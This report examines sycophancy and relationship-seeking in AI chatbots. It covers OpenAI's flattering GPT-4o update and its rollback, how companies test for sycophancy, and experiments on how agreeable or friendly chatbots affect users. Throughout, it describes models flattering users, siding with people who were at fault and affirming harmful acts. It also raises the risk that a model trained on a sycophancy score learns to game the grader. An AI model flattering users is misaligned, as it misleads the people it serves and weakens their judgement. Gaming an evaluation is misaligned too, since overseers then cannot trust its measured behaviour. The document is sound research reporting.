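The final version of the study, published in *Nature* in April 2026, has the same average effect as the 2025 preprint, but some details are weaker. Warm models did significantly worse than cold ones in 79% of the conditions, down from around 90% in the preprint, after the team added GPT-4o to that comparison. Sadness nearly doubled the gap in the preprint but increased it by 60% in the final paper, which uses a different baseline.

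The study is relevant to HH because OpenAI also meant the April update to improve ChatGPT's default personality. If warmth training alone can make a model less willing to contradict people, some of HH's flattery may have come from the personality work and some from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The study doesn't show how much came from each, since it used a simpler kind of training and mostly tested factual questions. But Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs that warm models also take the user's side too readily when giving personal advice.

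### A cooler model and a target for daily users

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT. This time the company trained directly against sycophancy by scoring the model's replies for it and using the score as a reward signal, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

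These are large improvements, and the live figures are more convincing because they come from real conversations. However, training a model on a score risks teaching it to score well without improving its behaviour. If OpenAI used a similar grader to measure the result, some of the apparent gain could be flattery that the grader no longer detects.

Many users disliked the change because they found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Altman soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. By October customers could also choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", as OpenAI had promised after the rollback. People who want bluntness can choose it, but those who most enjoy being agreed with can pick the friendliest setting, which may also be more sycophantic if the Oxford results apply.

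That same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included the goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In the spring, the company had used the same label for its effort to fix sycophancy.

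In December Altman declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirms that he sent a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. According to the Journal article in Low, he asked in the memo for this to be done through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer but not overly agreeable. The company also says it has adjusted its training so that user feedback cannot become too powerful. In the toy sum, this would mean keeping the weight on thumbs below the tipping point. OpenAI's claim may well be true, but outsiders would need the weights and scores to check it.

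OpenAI remained under pressure to grow. ChatGPT missed a separate target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and users protested again. The company said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the model every day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The Times had reported hundreds of millions, which would make the group several times larger. The figure also does not reliably measure how many people preferred GPT-4o, because after August they had to pay for it and choose it over the default.

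In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that it asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions when people want casual advice, which should, if anything, shorten conversations. It also uses more of the information ChatGPT has about the user. This could make its advice more useful, but OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, so the feature also needs testing for sycophancy.

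### How companies test for sycophancy now

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release because of the model's personality, even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks. In October 2025 it also introduced tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Emotional reliance is a separate problem from sycophancy, since a chatbot can encourage people to depend on it without agreeing with them.

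Anthropic's automatic grader checks whether Claude pushes back, keeps its position when challenged, praises ideas in proportion to their merit and speaks frankly. The overall sycophancy rate of 9% in conversations about personal guidance conceals large differences between topics. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, according to a passage from Anthropic's report quoted by Simon Willison. A grader has few facts to check against on these subjects, so these rates are probably less certain than the average. Even so, a breakdown like this is more useful than a single score. A breakdown by type of user might have exposed the simulated 2% of users who were hidden by an average.

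These numbers can't be used to rank the companies because they measure different things. OpenAI's 0.052 is a score on conversations chosen because they might provoke a bad reply, while Anthropic's 9% is a share of real conversations in which people wanted guidance. Each company also wrote its own definition and graded its own product. Independent checks are often much smaller. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find ChatGPT as flattering as ever. The journalist's own five tests did not confirm this, but they are too few to settle the matter.

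### Whether return visits show that ChatGPT is useful

Accused of chasing engagement, OpenAI says it counts return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This argument has some merit. People will probably come back if they get working code or a clear explanation of their lab results, and try a rival if they get nonsense.

HH is a good test of this defence because OpenAI itself decided that HH was worse for users than the version it replaced. If the four employees are right, users nevertheless came back more often with HH, so the return rate was misleading. OpenAI could reply that HH also had better memory and fresher data, and it is quite possible that users returned for those despite the flattery. But then the return rate combined a real improvement with a serious fault, and OpenAI could not have detected the fault from that rate alone.

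People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. Yet training on those signals raised the number of daily users by what one of these people called a "wow" bump. The tests could have missed other improvements, because a chatbot can get better at drafting emails or cheering people up without getting better at science. In OpenAI's study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though unhappy people may use ChatGPT more.

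OpenAI could test its claim more directly by asking a random sample of users, some weeks after they sought advice, how things had turned out. It could then check whether the versions of ChatGPT with the highest return rates also gave the advice that worked best. In August 2025 it said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. To learn whether flattery itself brings people back, it would also have to compare two versions that differ only in how much they flatter, which the test of HH did not do.

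## Experiments on whether people return to a chatbot that agrees with them

Academic researchers have run better-controlled comparisons than OpenAI's test of HH, giving people chatbots that differ mainly in whether they take the user's side. The best known is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The researchers found that people trusted a sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, and concluded that sycophancy "drives engagement".

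That conclusion holds only if chatbots side with people more often than they should, people prefer this to the alternative, and people actually come back because of it, rather than just telling a researcher that they would. There is good evidence that chatbots take people's side, but evidence that people come back for it is limited.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. The human answers came from Reddit, mostly as top-voted comments, and from professional columnists. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer affirmed what the user had done or wanted to do. The team's measure leaves out answers without a clear verdict:

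endorsement rate = affirming answers / (affirming answers + non-affirming answers)

According to the paper, the models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", which Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported as "49 percent more likely". The figure is a difference in percentage points. A table in the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published under the same title as the paper, lists the human rate as 39.1% and the models' rates as between 77.2% and 94.3%. The models average 87.4%, about 48 points above the humans and more than twice their rate. A relative increase of 49% would put the models' average at about 58%, lower than any of them scored.

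These rates exclude answers in which the judge found no explicit verdict. Such answers made up 57% to 86% of the total for each model and 68% for the humans. Across all answers, GPT-4o explicitly affirmed the user in 19%, GPT-5 in 39% and the humans in 12%. Two of the smaller models affirmed the user about as often as the humans did.

A high endorsement rate does not by itself show sycophancy, because many people who ask for advice have a sensible plan. A better test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. In a third set, of 6,560 statements about deceit, self-harm and other harmful acts, the models affirmed 47% on average, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek.

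All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's more recent figures come from a million conversations with Claude in March and April 2026, or about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. Its 9% rate for personal guidance can't be compared directly with Cheng's 87%, because Cheng and colleagues counted every explicit approval, deserved or not. Claude's 25% rate in conversations about relationships is the closest match to the Reddit quarrels. Anthropic also reports that the improvement in its next model extended beyond relationship advice, so the problem may be shrinking, at least at Anthropic.

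### Telling people they were right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read one reply. In one dilemma, a man tells his parents about his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas hosted by his sister-in-law, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier.

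The team chose dilemmas in which Reddit users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not, and used GPT-4o's own answers as the sycophantic replies. To produce the critical replies, they had GPT-4o rewrite those answers to reach the opposite verdict, following the argument of the Reddit comment. In the pregnancy case, the sycophantic reply tells the man that he was as cautious as he could be and should not feel guilty. The critical reply says his actions were poorly thought out and that such insensitivity may be why his sister-in-law isn't close to the family.

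In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The system prompt instructed the model to view the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, and in both cases to be polite and empathic.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7:

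| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with varied tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, with varied label | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Making amends meant apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. In the imagined dilemmas, participants also wrote a message to the other person. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the messages written after a critical reply, compared with 50% of those written after a sycophantic one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although nobody had to send the message.

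In the two experiments for which the paper gives percentages, people also rated the replies of the chatbot that agreed with them 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted it 6% to 9% more. They rated their likelihood of using it for similar questions in future 13% higher.

That last figure is the main support for the claim about engagement. In the live chat, it was a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, not 13% more visits. People filled in the scale right after a conversation that the researchers had paid them to have.

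### Why a friendly tone and an AI label changed little

In the first experiment, half the participants read replies, including critical ones, that GPT-4o had rewritten in the voice of a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there". The friendly tone had no significant effect on whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. The label made no significant difference to their judgement either.

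With machine-like wording, agreement raised people's belief that they were right by 2.07 points. A friendly tone did not significantly change this increase. According to the confidence interval in the preprint, it could have reduced the increase by about half a point at most.

The most likely reason is that neither the tone nor the label changed the verdict or the arguments for it. In the live chats, the sycophantic model raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, while the critical model raised it much more often. Someone who hears only arguments for their own side has little reason to apologise, however warm or cold the wording. This analysis was exploratory, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

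When the label led people to believe that an AI had written a reply, they trusted it less, rated it lower and were less inclined to come back, but they were just as convinced by it. Knowing that a machine had written the reply gave them a general reason to doubt it, but no information about how the sister-in-law felt. People also did not easily recognise the bias. In written comments after the live chat, 7% of those with the sycophantic chatbot called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those with the critical one.

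Tone may matter more for whether people want to return. In the preprint, agreement raised willingness to use the chatbot again by 0.83 points when the wording was machine-like, but by only about 0.26 when it was friendly. People may mind criticism less when it comes in a friendly voice. If so, a warm and candid chatbot would lose few users. But the result is uncertain, because the *Science* paper reports the same coefficient for moral trust and no such effect on willingness to return.

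### Agreement about politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar preference when people talked about politics. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the three experiments. In the first, 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to validate their view, told to question it, or given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and also measured engagement.

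People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more, and talking to them made people's opinions more extreme and certain. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect on opinions. People also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. They saw the chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and the one that disagreed as highly biased, although both were instructed to take a side.

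The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three different models, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots presented facts for or against the person's view, while others only validated or disagreed. People's opinions hardened mainly because of one-sided facts, while their enjoyment came mainly from validation. A chatbot might therefore be able to acknowledge someone's view, give them the facts on both sides and still be pleasant to talk to, but the experiment did not include that combination.

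Rathje and colleagues report that people "consistently preferred and chose to interact with" the sycophantic models over the disagreeable ones. Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* adds that disagreeable chatbots lowered people's intention to use them again, though its summary contradicts the researchers' abstract on another point. Which chatbot people choose is better evidence of engagement than how they rate it. But these people chose between a chatbot that agrees and one that argues, and few companies are considering selling a chatbot that argues.

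### Compared with what?

In an invented example, people rate their willingness to return at 4.0 for a critical chatbot, 4.7 for a neutral one and 4.8 for a sycophantic one. Researchers who tested only the critical and sycophantic chatbots would find a gap of 0.8 and attribute it to sycophancy, even though 0.7 of it came from people's dislike of criticism.

The live chat experiment in *Science* has a serious problem because its critical chatbot was instructed to find every participant in the wrong, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen kinds of quarrel in which either side might have a point. Some people may have trusted that chatbot less because it was unfair to them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies for agreement. Their sycophantic chatbot was realistic, however. The ordinary GPT-4o and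 GPT-5 endorsed the users' actions about as often when given the same conversations.

For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), including Cheng and Lee, built a neutral chatbot using two calls to GPT-4o, one to write a reply and another to remove any validating language left in it. In one study, 500 people each described a personal situation and exchanged three messages with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. The researchers then asked which one they would most like to keep talking to.

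Most people (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. The preference for agreement is therefore more than a dislike of criticism, though 45.4% preferred a chatbot that did not take their side. The neutral chatbot may also have been at a disadvantage, because deleting every affirming phrase can remove ordinary kindness.

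For a company, the more relevant comparison is with the chatbot it already offers. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, one instructed to judge claims on their merits, one instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one instructed to be strongly sycophantic. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week, and in another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written.

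In the policy discussions, people rated their satisfaction with the objective version 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default. They also trusted the objective version less and found it less respectful. But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the default on any of these ratings. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small advantage, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as the gap between the default and objective versions.

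The default version was already agreeable, matching the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one standard test, where an even-handed model would score about 50%. On another test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. The objective version ended up correct on 81.9% of questions, the default on 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version on 8.7%. The default was therefore considerably less reliable than the objective version, and the strongly sycophantic version received no more approval than the default.

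These results are consistent with those of Ibrahim and colleagues if approval rises with agreement up to a point and then levels off. People would then prefer a chatbot that validates them to one that never does, but a chatbot that already validates most people would gain little approval by doing it more. The two teams used different tasks and models, so this is only a plausible reading. If it is correct, companies have less to gain from extreme sycophancy than the experiments with critical chatbots suggest, but they may still lose approval by making their current chatbots more candid. How much they would lose is uncertain, because Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the objective version's judgements or the way it expressed them.

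### When flattery puts people off

Some people dislike flattery. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, asked people to read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot on many statements. The answers fell into three groups: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's view without questioning it), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation).

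Raters' interest in using the chatbot themselves was related to these qualities in quite different ways. The table gives the correlations in two samples of nearly 300 people each, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

| How the chatbot came across | Trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritically agreeing | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.07 |
| Obsequious | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.18 and −0.23 |
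| Excited | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.32 |

People who found a chatbot obsequious trusted it less and were less interested in using it. This may be partly why GPT-4o's gushing replies annoyed so many people in April 2025. Raters seem to have liked enthusiasm, which a chatbot can show without agreeing with anyone.

The correlations can't show that flattery drove people away, since someone who already dislikes a chatbot may be quicker to call it a flatterer. The raters were also reading praise for a stranger, which probably made it look more excessive, and the recipients might have been more forgiving. In the experiments above, sycophancy did not significantly lower trust or willingness to return among people who talked to a chatbot. Flattery may well repel some users, but the direct evidence for this comes from people who were rating praise given to others.

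### Three weeks of agreement

The main study by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. People in three of the groups each had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth group used no chatbot. The researchers chose topics in which people were tempted to do something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because uncritical support could do harm.

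By the end of the experiment, people with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). The sycophantic group did not spend less time with others. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered this outcome in advance as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

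The researchers suggest that participants began to compare the people in their lives with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and participants were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to a friend or relative. The paper's claim that human contact comes to feel "more effortful" rests on a separate experiment, in which 592 people had one conversation with a chatbot and then predicted how hard it would be to make someone close to them understand. The experiment did not include that second conversation.

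The study also found no clear sign that people tired of being agreed with over three weeks, at least when the sycophantic chatbot had the same instructions on tone as the neutral one. Over the 12 conversations, people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version, even though it had no memory of earlier sessions. Their mood after each conversation did not improve over the same period.

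### Whether anyone came back

Neither Cheng's team nor Ibrahim's measured how often people returned to a chatbot of their own accord. The closest measure in the three-week study is the share of people who stayed to the end. About 84% of those assigned to a chatbot completed all 12 conversations, with no significant difference between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. This is only weak evidence that agreement does not strongly affect whether people come back, because the researchers paid participants for their time and gave them a bonus for finishing, which was a good reason to keep talking to a chatbot they disliked.

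In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people averaged 3.57 exchanges with the objective version and 3.28 with the strongly sycophantic one, a difference well within chance. People rated the objective chatbot lower but exchanged about as many messages with it, which shows that ratings and use can differ. However, conversations were limited to seven exchanges, and people in paid studies often stop once they have done what the task requires.

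Evidence from ordinary use is limited because, unlike in the experiments, nobody assigns users at random. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports on Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In rare cases, Claude had undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, and those people at first rated the conversations positively. This confirms that real users can approve of conversations that are bad for them, but here too, ratings don't measure whether people come back. The employees' claim that HH brought people back is about actual visits, but HH changed more than the amount of flattery.

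Sycophancy may still drive engagement. People prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to one that opposes them, and many also prefer it to a neutral one, so this preference probably sometimes affects which chatbot they use next. But habit, price and answer quality also affect that choice, and a preference people express after three messages may fade over a month of use.

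## A month-long trial of chatbots that seek a relationship

Kirk and colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute had people talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly it sought a relationship rather than how readily it agreed. The friendliest version joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and acted as if it cared about the user. The coldest was formal and impersonal. People found the friendlier versions more engaging, but most of that difference had disappeared by the end of the month. Over the same month, people became sadder about their conversations ending.

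### How a steering vector sets the dose

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the result to the next layer. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

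The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how strongly the vector changes the activations. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but take an example with two. If the activations are (2.0, −1.0) and the vector is (0.4, 0.6), a λ of 0.5 gives (2.2, −0.7) and a λ of −1 gives (1.6, −1.6). The later layers then work from the altered numbers. With a λ of 0, the model behaves as usual.

To find a vector for relationship-seeking, the team had language models write 5,510 test cases that paired replies inviting a bond with replies avoiding one. They then trained vectors, leaving the model unchanged, so that adding a vector made the inviting replies more likely and subtracting it made the avoiding replies more likely. They trained 32 vectors on two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and chose one that strongly changed the chatbot's manner without making it much less coherent. The chosen vector acts on layer 31 of the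 70-billion-parameter model.

A prompt can also make a chatbot friendlier, but it is unclear how much friendlier "be very friendly" makes it than "be friendly". When another model scored the replies on a ten-point scale, each unit of λ raised relationship-seeking by 2.39 points. Equivalent steps in the wording of a prompt raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 0.78 in GPT-4o. Some of this difference may come from the models, since the team steered Llama but prompted Claude and GPT-4o. *Psychological steering of large language models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) tested both methods across 14 models and found that vectors beat prompts in 11, working as "approximately linear control knobs".

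A participant can also override a prompt. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, for example with "talk to me like we're close friends", the prompted models' scores moved by about four points, while the steered model's scores moved by less than 0.25. But that test used a λ of 1.5 in either direction, and the trials used weaker steering, which may have been easier to override.

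The trials used five versions, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the chatbot more relationship-seeking as λ increased, and about equally coherent at every setting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already somewhat relationship-seeking.

### Who talked to what

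The main trial began with 2,028 adults chosen to match the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes each weekday. The team randomly assigned each person a version of the chatbot and one of two subject areas. Half discussed emotional and personal matters such as health, work and relationships, and half debated UK policy with a chatbot that argued for each proposal. The team also gave half the participants a chatbot with memory, which received summaries of their earlier conversations.

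In a second trial, 1,506 people had only one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. This helps to separate the effects of a month's use from those of a single session. But the team did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so comparisons between them are less reliable than comparisons within each.

### An appeal that faded

The table compares the two friendly versions (λ of 0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1) in the four-week trial. All scales run from 0 to 100.

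| What people reported | Friendly versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot is likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| It understands me and I feel connected to it | +10.3 |
| I am sad that this week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| It is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| I will seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

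Friendliness made the chatbot more pleasant but didn't make it seem more useful. Its effect on engagement also fell steeply over time, which the average doesn't show. People rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first session, but only 4 points more after the twentieth.

Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session as their novelty wore off, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points. About half of the narrowing of the gap between them therefore came from people coming to like a chatbot that had seemed dull at first. At that rate, the gap would have disappeared after about another twelve sessions, but the trial ended too soon to tell whether it would have done so or levelled off.

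Engagingness, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at a λ of 0.5, and people liked the friendliest version less. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They suggest that a chatbot can claim more lived experience or display more emotion than people accept from a machine. They did not test this explanation, but the preliminary study suggests that incoherent replies are unlikely to be the reason.

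Memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot. They did notice it, scoring the chatbot 83.6 with memory and 33.0 without when asked whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, the friendly versions still seemed 13.2 points more personalised than the cold ones. A friendly manner may therefore give people some of the feeling of being known that companies hope to create with memory.

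Emotional topics affected engagement much like friendliness did. They made the chatbot 2.6 points more engaging in the first session, but no more engaging on average over the month. People found these conversations 4.3 points less helpful than the political ones.

### When wanting outlasts liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but people can want something without much liking it, as when someone keeps reaching for a phone that mostly bores them.

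Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how sad people said they felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over. It rose by 1.9 points a week on average across all versions. The paper's estimate, applied to the average dose in each group, implies that it rose about 0.9 points a week faster with the friendly versions than with the cold ones. Over the same period, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

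We would expect this pattern if wanting outlasted liking, but the measure is not ideal. Distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations. Attachment might well explain that rise, but a paid routine was also ending, and 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study, so some of the distress may have been about the study ending.

The researchers therefore also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so any time spent saying goodbye was unpaid. Even so, 44% chose to say goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than the others (65.6 against 35.9).

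Some of these people were probably just being polite, but the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. The paper describes this as "twice as likely", but doubling the odds doesn't double the probability. If 44% said goodbye after a month, doubled odds imply that about 28% did after one session, so a goodbye was about 1.6 times as likely after a month.

The goodbyes are weaker evidence about friendliness itself. They were most common with the moderately friendly chatbot but also fairly common with the coldest one, and the friendly and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. Some users of the coldest version may have hoped for a kinder ending. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to it felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

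A month with a friendly chatbot also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no detectable effect a month later. Talking about emotional matters for a month raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points compared with talking about politics, a slightly larger effect than friendliness had.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In two of their experiments, they asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one. Five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had asked for a human. In a separate 28-day study with 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. The topic of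 conversation may therefore affect people's future demand for AI company at least as much as the chatbot's manner does. However, both teams measured stated intentions rather than later use.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at each person's own course over the month:

| Liking | Wanting | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| rose | rose | 45.2% |
| fell | fell | 18.1% |
| rose | fell | 13.8% |
| fell | rose | 23.0% |

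They call the last group's pattern "dependency". They estimate that one more person fell into this group for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one. When people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly version were compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one, the estimate was one more for every 11. "Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, because the classification depends on the direction of change. Someone whose liking fell by a point while their Friday sadness rose by a point would count. People in this group did not necessarily neglect anything or find it hard to stop.

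People's growing attachment is more of a concern because a month with a friendly chatbot had no measurable effect, good or bad, on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection or general well-being. People felt slightly better right after a conversation with a friendly version, but this benefit shrank over the month.

People who talked about their emotions ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. This doesn't mean the emotional conversations did harm. Compared with people who had only one session, the emotional group was about the same and the policy group was better off. This comparison is across the two trials, so it is only suggestive, but it raises the possibility that arguing about policy did people more good than discussing their problems.

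### What this means for training

If a developer had asked people to rate the friendly and cold versions after one conversation, the friendly version's advantage would have been nearly three times as large as it was after twenty conversations. Many companies train chatbots on judgements of this kind, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's side-by-side comparisons.

The friendly versions were still ahead in the last session, so a one-session test would have correctly identified the more engaging chatbot, but it would have overstated the lasting difference. The size of that difference matters if friendliness has drawbacks. Suppose a company will accept a small loss of accuracy in return for at least 8 points of engagingness (an invented threshold). The friendly chatbot easily meets that threshold after one session but falls short by the fourth week. A test lasting one working week would not have helped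 much, since at the trial's average rate of decline the gap would still have been between 9 and 10 points on the Friday.

Training on such ratings would tend to push a chatbot towards a λ of about 0.5 rather than maximum friendliness, because people disliked too much friendliness. That λ also produced the most attachment, and a company could choose it by asking only which chatbot people enjoyed. But if the company waited, it could also discover that people grow to like a more reserved chatbot.

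### What the trial leaves open

The trial cannot show whether friendliness makes people use a chatbot more, because the researchers scheduled the sessions. Participants earned £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week, and 91% of those who started reached the end. They were no more likely to drop out with one version than with another, but this is weak evidence about retention because they were paid, as in the three-week study of sycophantic chatbots. Each week, participants also discussed with the chatbot whether they would continue with the study, but the researchers are keeping those results for a separate paper.

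It is also uncertain how much of the appeal came from relationship-seeking. The vector was meant to change only that trait, but it also made the model more sycophantic. On standard tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a λ of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trials used a narrower range, but the friendly versions probably still agreed with people more than the cold ones did. People tend to prefer a chatbot that takes their side, so some of the 7.4 points may be due to agreement. A better test would vary relationship-seeking while holding sycophancy constant. It would also test components such as humour and simulated emotion separately, because they may have quite different effects.

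### People who chose a companion

The participants in these trials were a cross-section of the public, and few had used a companion app. Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers people who had sought out such chatbots. Those who used them mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower on well-being, on what appears to be a seven-point scale, than equally intensive users with other main purposes. The gap persisted but was smaller when the researchers identified companionship use from people's own descriptions or from their chat records.

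More intensive use went with higher well-being overall, but the association depended on why people used the app. For people whose main purpose was not companionship, each step up in intensity went with 0.30 points more well-being. For companionship users, the paper's estimates imply practically no change (0.30 − 0.31). Telling the chatbot more about oneself went with clearly lower well-being among companionship users and slightly higher well-being among the others. Neither difference appeared when the researchers grouped people by their own descriptions instead of their stated main purpose, so both need confirming.

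The word "intensity" is also a little misleading. According to the survey's supplement, Zhang and colleagues' scale included whether people were proud to tell others they used the chatbots and whether they would be sorry to lose them. Someone who is happy and unembarrassed about using chatbots would score highly on pride, so the link with well-being may have little to do with hours of chatting.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse". A survey taken at a single time cannot establish that chatbots caused this. Unhappy people may be more likely to look for a companion, and users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose. Both explanations could be true. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate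 feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a year-long study, also observational, of adults in four English-speaking countries, in which loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots and companionship with chatbots seemed to lead to more loneliness.

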